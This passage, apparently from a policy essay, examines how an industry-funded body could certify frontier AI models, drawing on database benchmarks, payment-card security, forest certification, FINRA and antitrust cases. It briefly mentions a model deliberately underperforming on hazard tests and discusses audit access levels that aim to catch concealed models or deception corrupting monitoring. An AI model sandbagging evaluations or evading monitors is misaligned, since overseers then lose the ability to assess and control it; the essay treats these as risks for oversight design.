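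The council also made audits compulsory. According to Tech Monitor, it had previously only recommended them. An auditor licensed by the council and paid by the vendor had to approve each result before publication, and members then had 60 days to review it. Shanley considers the audits very effective, though an administrator is likely to view them favorably.

Even when auditors enforce the rules, a test can measure the wrong thing. The council designed another benchmark, TPC-D, to measure how fast a database answers questions that nobody has prepared for. But the questions were public, and vendors developed software that worked out parts of the answers in advance. ESJ's *Microsoft Meets Oracle Challenge (Sort of)* (1999) reports that Oracle's time on one question fell by a factor of roughly 1,750, from 1,315.5 seconds in April 1998 to 0.75 seconds in February 1999. The second test used no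 more processors than the first, and they were only 19% faster.

None of this broke the rules, and the software was useful to businesses that run the same reports every week. The council's solution was to split the benchmark into TPC-R, which would allow advance preparation, and TPC-H, which would restrict it (Shanley, 1999, *TPC Benchmark Status*). ARC Prize similarly published two scores for OpenAI's Astra, one for each harness.

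The council later lost some of its influence. It once had 40 to 45 members, but by 2008 it had 25. In *New Direction for TPC*, Stonebraker (2009) complained that the council was slow and seemed dominated by vendors. Major sellers of data warehouses ignored its TPC-H benchmark, and some of the leading systems used a terabyte of disk to hold 30 gigabytes of data, a set-up few customers would buy.

Vendors also still make claims that no auditor has checked. In November 2021, the software company Databricks announced an audited result 2.2 times faster than the previous record, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021). It also published an unaudited comparison with its rival Snowflake. Snowflake objected in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021) that its system had run the test for $267, not the $1,791 Databricks had reported.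 It also said that the main database companies had largely stopped publishing new results.

In a similar dispute in June 2026, melvyn (2026) accused Databricks in *Benchmarks and Obscurantism* of showing a competing product, ClickHouse, crashing on TPC-H data without disclosing the hardware or settings. The writer, who works for ClickHouse, could not reproduce the crash. Both complaints come from competitors, but they concern comparisons made outside the council's process. TPC's *Who We Are* now lists only one certified auditor.

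### Payment card security

Before 2004, each card company had its own security rules for businesses that handled card numbers. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) names four programmes, from Visa, MasterCard, American Express and Discover. A shop that accepted all four cards had to follow four sets of rules.

Visa and MasterCard decided to combine their data protection programmes. In SC Media's *Visa and MasterCard act to align data protection*, John Verdeschi of MasterCard said the two programmes had the same goal but different documents, definitions and standards. "It became clear that this was a noncompetitive issue", he said. Visa expected the change to save money. The first version of Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) is dated 15 December 2004. Its 12 requirements include firewalls and encryption.

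American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB then joined Visa and MasterCard in founding the PCI Security Standards Council, announced on 7 September 2006. The council maintains the standard and approves assessors, so a shop no longer needs a different assessor for each card (PCI Security Standards Council, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006). Each card company still enforces the standard itself.

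Card companies enforce the PCI Data Security Standard through contracts. A shop needs a bank to process its card payments, and the bank needs the card companies. Hirsch (2007), in *Merchants Can No Longer Ignore the PCI Data Security Standard*, describes how the card companies hold the banks responsible, and the banks in turn hold the shops responsible. If thieves steal card data from a shop that was breaking the rules, the shop can face a fine of up to $500,000 and may have to cover the fraudulent charges. A card company can also stop the shop from accepting its cards, which would close many businesses.

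The card companies seldom used these powers at first. Visa fined banks a total of $4.6 million in 2006, equal to about nine maximum fines. It also offered $20 million in rewards to banks whose merchants complied. Only merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year needed an independent audit, and the rest could certify themselves.

Even with this much leverage, progress was slow. Hirsch cites Visa's estimate that only 22% of the largest merchants complied more than a year after the standard took effect. Sullivan, in *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud*, a 2010 Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, reports that half of the largest American merchants missed a September 2007 deadline. Compliance can also fall. According to Verizon figures in Security Management's *Payment Problems*, the share of organisations in full compliance dropped from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in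 2019.

Certification also did not reliably prevent theft. Sullivan notes that hackers broke into some merchants that had passed. Lenient auditors and inadequate scans may have let merchants with weak security pass. Hirsch warned that auditors interpreted the rules on alternatives to encryption differently, so a merchant could look for a lenient one. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) found that council-approved commercial scanners, which check websites for weaknesses, missed some of the flaws in its test cases.

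It is hard to tell whether the standard reduced fraud. Sullivan estimates that in 2006, fraud cost 9.2 cents per $100 of card payments in the United States, about the same as in Britain but well above France (5.0 cents) and Australia (2.4 cents). Most large American merchants had yet to comply then, and the United States also relied on older card technology. Sullivan complains that the American industry did not publish regular fraud statistics, so nobody could properly compare losses before and after the standard took effect. A new AI scheme could avoid this problem by counting incidents from its first day, including those that involve uncertified models.

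Merchants also objected to how the card companies ran the council. Over 500 companies could vote for a board of advisers, but the five founders owned the council and filled its executive committee. In June 2009, several merchant groups wrote to ask for changes. One criticism was that the card companies' rules required merchants to store card details to settle disputes, and the security standard did not change those rules. Sullivan concludes that the standard favoured card issuers over merchants, and that this may have slowed its adoption.

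The PCI Security Standards Council's *Celebrating 20 Years* reports that the advisory board has since grown from 31 seats to 64. The council's *Founding Members* states that the founders still share ownership and governance equally. A small developer that SAFA invited to join an advisory board might reasonably ask whether the board could overrule anyone.

### Forests with two certificates

Forest certification began as a way for buyers to find wood from well-managed forests without relying on the seller's word. Reuters Events traces the two main North American schemes to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year or two later. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sustainable Forestry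 Initiative*, SFI is now the world's largest single forest standard by area.

Both schemes require audits by accredited outside firms. They have far less power over timber companies than a card company has over a shop, and a timber company that finds one scheme too strict can apply to the other if its customers accept the change.

Competition arguably made SFI stricter. In 2001, the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, compared the two schemes. According to Trellis' *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative* (2005), the study found that SFI might not cover the full range of environmental and social concerns, often assumed that existing laws would address them, and lacked a consistent way to track wood from the forest to the shop. The study is more credible than most because both schemes helped sponsor it, along with the retailer Home Depot, according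 to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*.

By 2012, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) had a standard for tracking wood. FSC-US's *Forest Stewardship Council vs. Sustainable Forestry Initiative* (2012) compared it with the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC's) own. SFI's *Comparing SFI and FSC Certification Standards* (2023) describes the two organisations as much alike, with boards that represent environmental, social and economic interests, compulsory outside audits and public consultation. SFI seems to have moved towards FSC's procedures. Competition may not be the only reason, since European rules on illegal logging also made wholesalers document where their wood came from.

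Certification schemes with similar procedures can still set different rules for managing forests. Sierra Club's *The FSC US Certification Standards* (2022) argues that FSC remained stronger on core environmental and social aims even after SFI revised its standards that year. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has long supported FSC.

There is also some evidence of pressure in the other direction. When FSC moved towards requiring protection for large undisturbed forests, the biggest Canadian logging companies began promoting SFI, according to NRDC's *The World Needs Sustainable Forestry*. NRDC is another campaign group, but the incentive it describes is plausible. A scheme that tightens its rules risks losing members to a rival, and if it holds back to keep them, outsiders will not see the stricter rule it might have written.

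Supporters of competition between certification schemes point to the cost of stricter rules. According to Timberbiz, a paper by Brooks Mendell and Amanda Hamsley Lang found that FSC's rules reduced the amount of timber owners could harvest from the same land, and warned against giving FSC a monopoly. Competition lets landowners avoid costly rules, whether those rules protect a great deal or very little.

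Better evidence would come from measuring what happens in the forests. In a doctoral thesis, Kadam (2022) set out to test whether SFI led loggers to follow recommended practices more often and whether FSC helped biodiversity. Almost three decades after both schemes began, Kadam wrote that it was unclear whether their different standards affected environmental outcomes. Competition probably improved SFI's procedures, but its effect on the strictness of either scheme's forestry rules remains uncertain.

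The rivalry also affected auditors. In *A Monopolist in the Trees*, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) complains that FSC's members voted to stop certifiers from "falsely promoting less rigorous competing standards as equivalent". FSC planned to review certifiers' advertising when they applied for accreditation. SFI saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors, while FSC could fairly say it was preventing misleading claims. The same dispute could easily arise in AI, where some firms already audit for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001.

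### What carries over to AI

| | Databases | Payment cards | Forests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Eight computer companies | Five card companies | Environmental groups and traders for FSC; a timber trade group for SFI | Three developers, if SAFA launches |
| Who must meet the rules | The founders and their competitors | Mostly shops and payment processors | Forest owners and timber firms | The founders and their competitors |
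| Main penalty | The council strikes out the result | Fines or loss of card payments | Loss of the certificate | None announced |
| Likely cost of a mistaken pass | A buyer gets a slow system | Thieves steal card data | Loggers damage a forest | Possibly mass casualties or a major cyberattack |

FINRA is missing from the table because, unlike these bodies, it has a federal agency behind it.

The database and card bodies both started with tests or rules that people had used for years. The industry had known DebitCredit for more than four years when the TPC published its version, and Visa's security programme dated from 2001. The things they covered, such as cash withdrawals and firewalls, also change slowly. Verizon counts 11 updates to PCI DSS in 21 years. The TPC still accepts results on TPC-C, a benchmark it approved in 1992, according to its *Submission Checklist*.

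No current AI test is likely to last that long. FrontierMath Tier 4 passed through its most useful range in about seven months. If SAFA launched in January 2027 and took as long as the TPC did to produce its first results, those results would appear in December 2028. Any test chosen at the start would probably be obsolete by then.

The TPC's procedures have lasted much longer than most of its tests. The TPC has retired TPC-A and TPC-D, but vendors still publish full disclosure reports, and auditors still check results on the main benchmarks. An AI body could adopt those procedures immediately and replace the tests as often as necessary. It could also require audits from the start. The TPC made them compulsory only after more than five years and a public scandal.

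The TPC has some experience of how much harder AI is to test, because it is developing a benchmark for generative AI that will measure speed, cost and output quality. TPC's *Newsletter* (2025) calls reproducibility a major hurdle, because small changes in a request's wording, or even in the hardware, can change the result. A certifier of dangerous capabilities would have the same difficulty, and would also have to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

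Shared schemes normally start with a small group of companies. Eight were enough to start shared database testing and two to create the first card standard, so three developers could plausibly start an AI scheme. The theory of why companies join such schemes also supports this, since in a joint launch no company has to go first.

The card companies had an easier task, though, because they were writing rules mostly for other businesses. Verdeschi could call merchants' security a noncompetitive issue because Visa and MasterCard did not compete over whose merchants were more secure. AI developers would be writing rules for their own models, and they do compete over safety, at least to attract customers and staff. In that respect they resemble the database vendors, who needed outside auditors and a way to challenge one another's results.

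Challenges from rivals might work rather well for AI. A database vendor wants a high score, so its rivals look for exaggeration. An AI developer has reason to want a low score on a hazard test, and a rival could challenge that score by showing that the released model can do more. Rivals have the skill and a commercial reason to do this. The scheme would have to hear such cases in private, however, because a full disclosure report on a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon.

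**Who can compel use.** The card companies succeeded to the extent they did because shops could hardly manage without them. Nobody has comparable power over a frontier developer. A cloud company could refuse to host uncertified models, but two of the largest, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI and might not want to enforce rules against themselves. Without such pressure, a strict AI scheme would be in FSC's position, because a developer that disliked its thresholds could help found a more lenient one.

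Half of the largest merchants missed a deadline set by companies that could cut off their card payments, so compulsion alone would not be enough. The merchants had little say in the standard and paid most of the cost. If SAFA's founders ever gained similar power over smaller developers, they would probably get better results by giving those developers votes first.

**The stakes of an error.** All three industries could survive their mistakes and learn from them. A company that bought a slow database could replace it, and banks could reissue stolen cards even after large breaches. *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems* (Sullivan 2014) reports that hackers took 130 million card records from the payment processor Heartland and, in late 2013, data on 40 million cards from a single retailer. Clearing an old forest comes closest to the harm a dangerous AI model could do, because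 the forest may take centuries to recover.

An AI scheme could therefore copy the TPC's audits before publication, but it should not rely on a 60-day review afterwards. If TPC members find a fault during that review, the council can remove the result, and the buyer has lost some money at worst. But withdrawing a certificate from a wrongly approved open-weight model after 60 days will not recall the copies already downloaded.

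## Can a certifier paid by developers be trusted?

The companies that a certifier of frontier AI judges would also pay most of its costs, decide which models it could test, and employ many of the people qualified to test them. This dependence could make its verdicts more lenient even if no one acted dishonestly.

Nguyen and colleagues consider bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis the closest analogy to developers funding their own evaluators. Companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose the client to a more generous rival.

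An evaluator can be under pressure even when it takes no money. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment, but it can examine Anthropic's next model before release only if Anthropic agrees. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to future models may avoid findings that could jeopardise that access. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a conclusion softened for this reason from one that was simply cautious.

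Qualified auditors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in testing frontier AI for safety. Many other experts own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of that developer but let them help if they disclosed the shares, because excluding them altogether might leave too few auditors.

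### FINRA's income and supervision

FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis took as his model, has the same conflict of interest. According to FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies*, fees from member firms fund its operations and taxpayers contribute nothing. The fees depend partly on how much members trade and earn. FINRA (2026) reports that its operating revenue rose by $43.5 million, or 2.7%, in 2025, which implies a total of about $1.65 billion.

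GAO (2024), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, counts more than 3,300 firms under FINRA's authority, so the average is about $500,000 a firm. An AI certifier would have far fewer payers. If three founders shared its costs equally, each would supply a third of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as the point at which one client threatens its independence. With equal shares, a certifier would need at least seven payers to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues name seven developers as having safety policies, so even if all of them paid, the certifier would meet only the 15% limit. They concede that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

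FINRA's board sets the fees and can return them. In its budget summary, FINRA (2026) reports returning $100 million of 2025 fees and $50 million of 2024 fees, and expects its reserves to grow by $165 million in 2026. These figures make it hard to blame weak enforcement on a lack of money, though a non-profit that collects too much should arguably return the excess.

Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues describe a remaining worry, "composition drift", in which the public governors develop their own conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities.

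The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) counts 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programmes begun in fiscal years 2021–2023, on subjects including conflicts of interest and openness about governance. After an earlier GAO recommendation, the SEC set performance goals for this work in 2022 and reported meeting them. Before the SEC set those goals, Emily Gordy, a former FINRA enforcement official, had called its oversight "a little loose", according to InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*. She added that GAO had not found weaknesses in FINRA's examinations of brokers.

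FINRA has a government supervisor, which in turn has an auditor. SAFA would reportedly have neither, even though it plans to decide who is qualified to audit its own founders.

### The 13 firms without a label

Critics say FINRA is too lenient even with this supervision. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than pay for compliance.

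FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that FINRA sets no target for fines, budgets as if it will collect none, and does not base pay on them. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects FINRA of fining firms to raise money, but it does not address Bennett's view that the fines are too low.

Enforcement has also declined. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports 431 disciplinary actions for 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before. The drop could mean weaker policing or better behaviour. The breakdown by firm size looks worse for FINRA. Lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* say that since 2020, formal actions have risen by more than 90% against small firms and fallen by about 32% against large ones, though they consider it debatable whether FINRA is singling out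 small firms.

The most specific criticism is that FINRA did not use a warning label when it should have. Since June 2023, it has been able to mark a brokerage publicly as "restricted" if the firm or its brokers have a long record of misconduct. SLCG Economic Consulting found that no firm received the label in the first year, and judged that at least 13 deserved it, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and brokers who came from expelled firms. SLCG has an interest in the matter, since it often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokers (Rozen, 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*).

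FINRA told Rozen that its evaluation process "is ongoing" and declined to say whether it had restricted anyone. Its rules provide a fuller defence. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* compares the process to a funnel, and FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

- FINRA counts six kinds of warning sign, such as settled complaints and pending investigations, and divides each count by the firm's number of brokers.
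- A firm enters the funnel if at least two of the results reach the thresholds for its size, though pending cases alone are not enough.
- Staff check whether the events really point to a high risk, and set aside duplicates.
- A firm that is in the funnel for the first time may dismiss brokers to get below the thresholds.
- Any firm still in the funnel can argue its case to staff, then ask for a hearing.

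SLCG could estimate from public records which firms would enter FINRA's process, but it could not see what happened to them after that. The 13 firms it identified therefore give good reason to question FINRA, but they do not prove that FINRA broke its own rules.

However, the rules themselves are lenient. A firm with 15 brokers and three settled complaints has a ratio of 0.20, exactly the threshold for its size. If it fires a broker who accounts for one of the complaints, the ratio falls to 2/14, or 0.14, and the firm is below the threshold on that measure. Rozen reports that firms did fire brokers to avoid the label. This may make customers safer, unless the broker finds work elsewhere. An AI scheme with a similar rule might let a developer withdraw a failing model and keep a clean record.

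FINRA has since used the power. In February 2026 it designated Reid & Rudiger as restricted and told the firm to set aside $133,000, and a FINRA hearing officer upheld both decisions in June. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), Spartan had 12 pending events among 110 brokers, more than twice the threshold ratio. FINRA's staff demanded a deposit of $1.851 million, but in July the hearing officer sent the case back to the staff for further consideration.

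These cases suggest that FINRA's hearing officers don't automatically support its staff, which counts in FINRA's favour. But a fair procedure can be slow. The hearing officer returned Spartan's case more than 13 months after FINRA measured the firm's record. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the disputed model more than once.

### Terms for evaluators inside companies

Evaluators have proposed terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group that METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. On 18 September 2026 it published a letter about "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

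- Developers must not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must have full control over what they write and disclose any conflicts of interest.
- Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited process for removing material such as trade secrets and private data.
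- Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and the evaluators' funding must be secure even then.
- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and should be able to talk to staff privately. Customers' sensitive data would be an exception.

The letter links to statements by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Nadella supporting embedding outside organisations. It names no developer that has accepted any of the five conditions, and none appears to have publicly adopted them since. The Forum also has a standard called AEF-1, but the letter's examples of early adoption come from the evaluators Transluce, METR and SecureBio. At the White House later that month, six companies promised independent assessments but did not agree to terms like these.

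Some current practice comes close to meeting some of the listed conditions. METR's review of Mythos 5.2 met the payment condition because it was unpaid, but Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR had far less access than a senior employee would have.

Under the condition on ownership, SAFA could not act as an embedded evaluator itself if its founders governed it. The condition on retaliation may be the hardest to meet, because it requires money that an angry developer cannot cut off, and the letter does not specify where that money would come from.

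Several signatories run organisations that would gain work from embedding. But they also ask for a ban on other significant business with developers, which could cost some of them income, so the letter is not simply a bid for contracts.

### What different levels of access can establish

Even a fully independent auditor can miss a danger if the company discloses too little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it.

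| Level | Access | What auditors can establish | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with several versions of a model, its written reasoning and limited internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring faults in safeguards | Skills that need better elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, with safeguards removed if necessary, plus computing records, internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the cases examined | Problems elsewhere in the company; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
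| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access to all models' parameters, relevant decisions and staff | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Whether the company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Unknown ways to evade the checks; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

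Suppose a developer sells one model and secretly uses a more dangerous one in its own research. An AAL-1 audit of the model on sale could be entirely accurate and still miss the second model. At AAL-2, auditors might notice computing time that the known models do not account for, but they would assume that nobody was deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors would track all major training runs and would probably find the second model unless the developer had tampered with the tracking. AAL-4 is meant to catch that tampering by checking the hardware directly.

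The proposed rules on independence also become stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and AAL-3 forbids auditors to depend on revenue from one client. The audits feasible today therefore have the least access and the weakest protection against conflicts.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it said that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Some of its authors work for evaluators that would sell such audits, so they have a reason to be optimistic. If each certificate stated its level, customers would at least not mistake three weeks of testing for an inspection of the whole company.

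### Why defenders want industry to pay

Hassabis wants industry to pay for most of the researchers and large-scale tests that a standards body would need. Kahn finds this politically attractive because the White House would not have to ask taxpayers for the money. Nguyen and colleagues agree that industry can "fund and staff most of what is missing", and note that the relevant expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

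The argument about money is weaker than the one about staff. At the paper's rough prices, two AAL-2 audits a year for each of six developers would cost about $12 million a year. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. So a government could afford a good deal of auditing. FINRA's two rebates alone would pay for all of these audits for more than 12 years.

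Experienced testers are harder to hire, whoever pays them. A certifier would have to recruit some from developers and would lose others to them. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers, so that fewer people treat it as a step towards a job at a frontier company.

They would also let developers pay for shared testing tools, but not for defining "safe" and "tested", which only neutral money could fund. This seems sensible, because a badly chosen definition would affect every later audit, while outsiders can inspect a shared tool for faults.

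Yoshua Bengio's call for a clear route from voluntary to mandatory rules also matters for a certifier's independence, because a developer that dislikes a voluntary certifier's verdict can leave and take its fees and models with it. If six members contributed equally, one departure would cost the certifier a sixth of its income. A broker can't leave FINRA so easily, because it would generally lose the right to deal with the public.

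Mandatory membership makes the certifier harder to intimidate, but it also gives a private body great power over businesses. In April 2026, two brokerages sued FINRA, arguing that its enforcement powers were unconstitutional (InvestmentNews, *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*, 2026).

### Four ways to limit the conflict

A levy would replace individual audit fees with a charge on every developer, perhaps in proportion to revenue. An auditor would then lose nothing by failing a particular model. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand auditing, but they found little evidence on how well alternative ways of paying auditors work, and they do not recommend one.

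FINRA already charges its members fees that resemble a levy, and critics still consider it lenient. A levy stops one unhappy client from taking its money elsewhere, but it does not stop the members as a group from wanting an easy regulator. A developer could also refuse to pay unless the law required it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that commit developers to providing both funding and access, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either one.

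Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor. Suppose that four of five auditors pass a dangerous model by mistake 5% of the time, and the fifth does so 50% of the time. A developer that can choose will pick the fifth and have an even chance of passing. If a lottery chooses, the chance falls to 14%:

(4 × 5% + 50%) / 5 = 14%

Auditors would also have less reason to please a developer, since doing so would not bring them more work. But the method depends on the quality and size of the pool of auditors. If only two organisations can competently test a model's skill with pathogens, a lottery changes little. The lottery would also expose each developer's secrets to more outsiders over time.

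An independent board majority is easier to arrange, because a new body can write it into its founding rules. FINRA's experience suggests that a public majority is not enough to make a certifier trustworthy. Even if developers did not appoint the independent members, those members would need rules about later jobs and investments. A board also cannot correct a weak audit if the auditors never saw the evidence. An independent majority may be most useful for protecting the other remedies, for instance by refusing to lower the levy after several models in a row fail.

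Publishing failures would be the cheapest remedy, but FINRA's members resisted it. The brokerage company Cetera warned that the "immediate stigma" of being labelled restricted would make a firm more likely to fail, according to FINRA's reply to comments. FINRA at first planned to keep the label private, but PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected that people could not make informed decisions without it. FINRA then proposed to publish the label, and the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 8312* allowed this in February 2023.

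As Cetera's warning suggests, a certifier may hesitate to fail any company if publishing the failure could ruin it, especially a company that pays a sixth of the certifier's budget. An AI certifier would also have to avoid telling attackers which model is best at helping them. It could publish the verdict, the auditor's name and the assurance level, and give the dangerous details only to the developer's board and the government.

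Publishing results also lets outsiders judge the certifier. SLCG could compare FINRA's labels with firms' records only because both were public. If an AI certifier published only passes, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ever turned a developer down.

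## What does the law allow, and what could make a certificate necessary?

When competing developers agree on a common test, American competition law applies to them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that wins damages normally receives three times its loss.

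### How companies turned safety codes against rivals

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, a 1982 US Supreme Court case, concerned a boiler part that cuts off the fuel before the boiler runs dry and explodes. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer.

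The engineers' society wrote the boiler code, which 46 states adopted. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. He and the chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a cutoff with a delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply, which went out on the society's stationery and in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen passed this on to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

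The Court held the society liable even though the two men had not acted for its benefit. It reasoned that the letter carried weight because of the society's reputation, and that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse. An AI certifier would run the same risk if an engineer on loan from one developer told a hospital that a rival's model did not meet the standard.

The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) arose from a vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, in the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code. A maker of plastic conduit had proposed the change, and an expert panel agreed. Before the final vote, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals.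 The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury later awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, which was tripled to $11.4 million.

The jury also found that Allied, the largest steel conduit maker, had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes. A developer that voted to keep open-weight models out of a scheme could therefore lose in court even if it followed every rule and sincerely believed those models were unsafe.

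The Supreme Court decided only whether governments' routine adoption of the code made Allied immune from the suit. It held that a company with a financial interest in a standard has no such immunity when it helps decide what the standard says. Allied could still have lobbied governments or argued its case to a neutral standards body. So the independent-majority board that Hassabis described would have a legal advantage as well as a political one, if developers presented evidence and left the voting to others.

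### The limited protection for standards bodies

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies in the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*. Courts must judge a qualifying body under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard, it can limit its liability to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. In a case the size of Allied Tube, it would owe $3.8 million instead of $11.4 million. The Act also covers checking whether products meet the standard, so it could protect certification.

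The Act's protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so a developer whose staff sat on the committee could still owe triple damages. The Act also does not protect agreements on prices or on dividing up a market.

To qualify, a body also needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. Balance means no single group dominates. If SAFA's three founders wrote the rules for everyone else, SAFA might not qualify for any protection.

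### Testing, excluding and slowing down

Agreeing on a test carries the least antitrust risk. The Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube* that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to sell certain products. But most lower courts apply the rule of reason to standards, because a standard based on expert judgment can help competition. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) expects most joint testing and sharing of incident reports to survive an antitrust challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models in 2025.

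Even without making an agreement, companies might compete less hard if they learned one another's launch dates or planned prices through reviews. A certifier should therefore keep its review calendar from its members, which would also protect their secrets.

Refusing to certify a rival is riskier, and how risky depends largely on the reason. Suppose independent experts test every model without its safeguards, and fail an open-weight model because it helped novices plan the release of a pathogen. The scheme could defend that decision with evidence about the model. Now suppose the founders vote to require filters that users cannot remove, which would exclude open-weight developers and might move their customers to the founders. A court might well see that vote as similar to the steel companies' vote.

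Joint enforcement would attract even closer scrutiny. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), which the Court cited in *Allied Tube*, a manufacturer complained that gas companies would not supply gas for its heater because it lacked a trade association's seal. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. Cloud companies that agreed to host only certified models would be in a similar position to the gas companies, and so would AI developers that tried to copy the card companies' enforcement by contract. A cloud company that made the decision alone would be much safer, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

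An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk of the three. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without considering the reasons. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

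Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in an earlier paper:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. This carries a considerable risk.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failure would still hold back another's product.
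- A law requires the pause. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

SAFA could resemble the shared auditor if it took on the power to coordinate a slowdown, which Hassabis wanted his Standards Body to have. A rule that kept a failed model off the market until its developer fixed it would look like an ordinary product standard, but a rule that stopped every developer's work after the same failure would look much more like a limit on output. SAFA would therefore face less legal risk if it only tested models, though it would also be less useful in an emergency. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help prove an unlawful agreement.

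### Requests for an exemption

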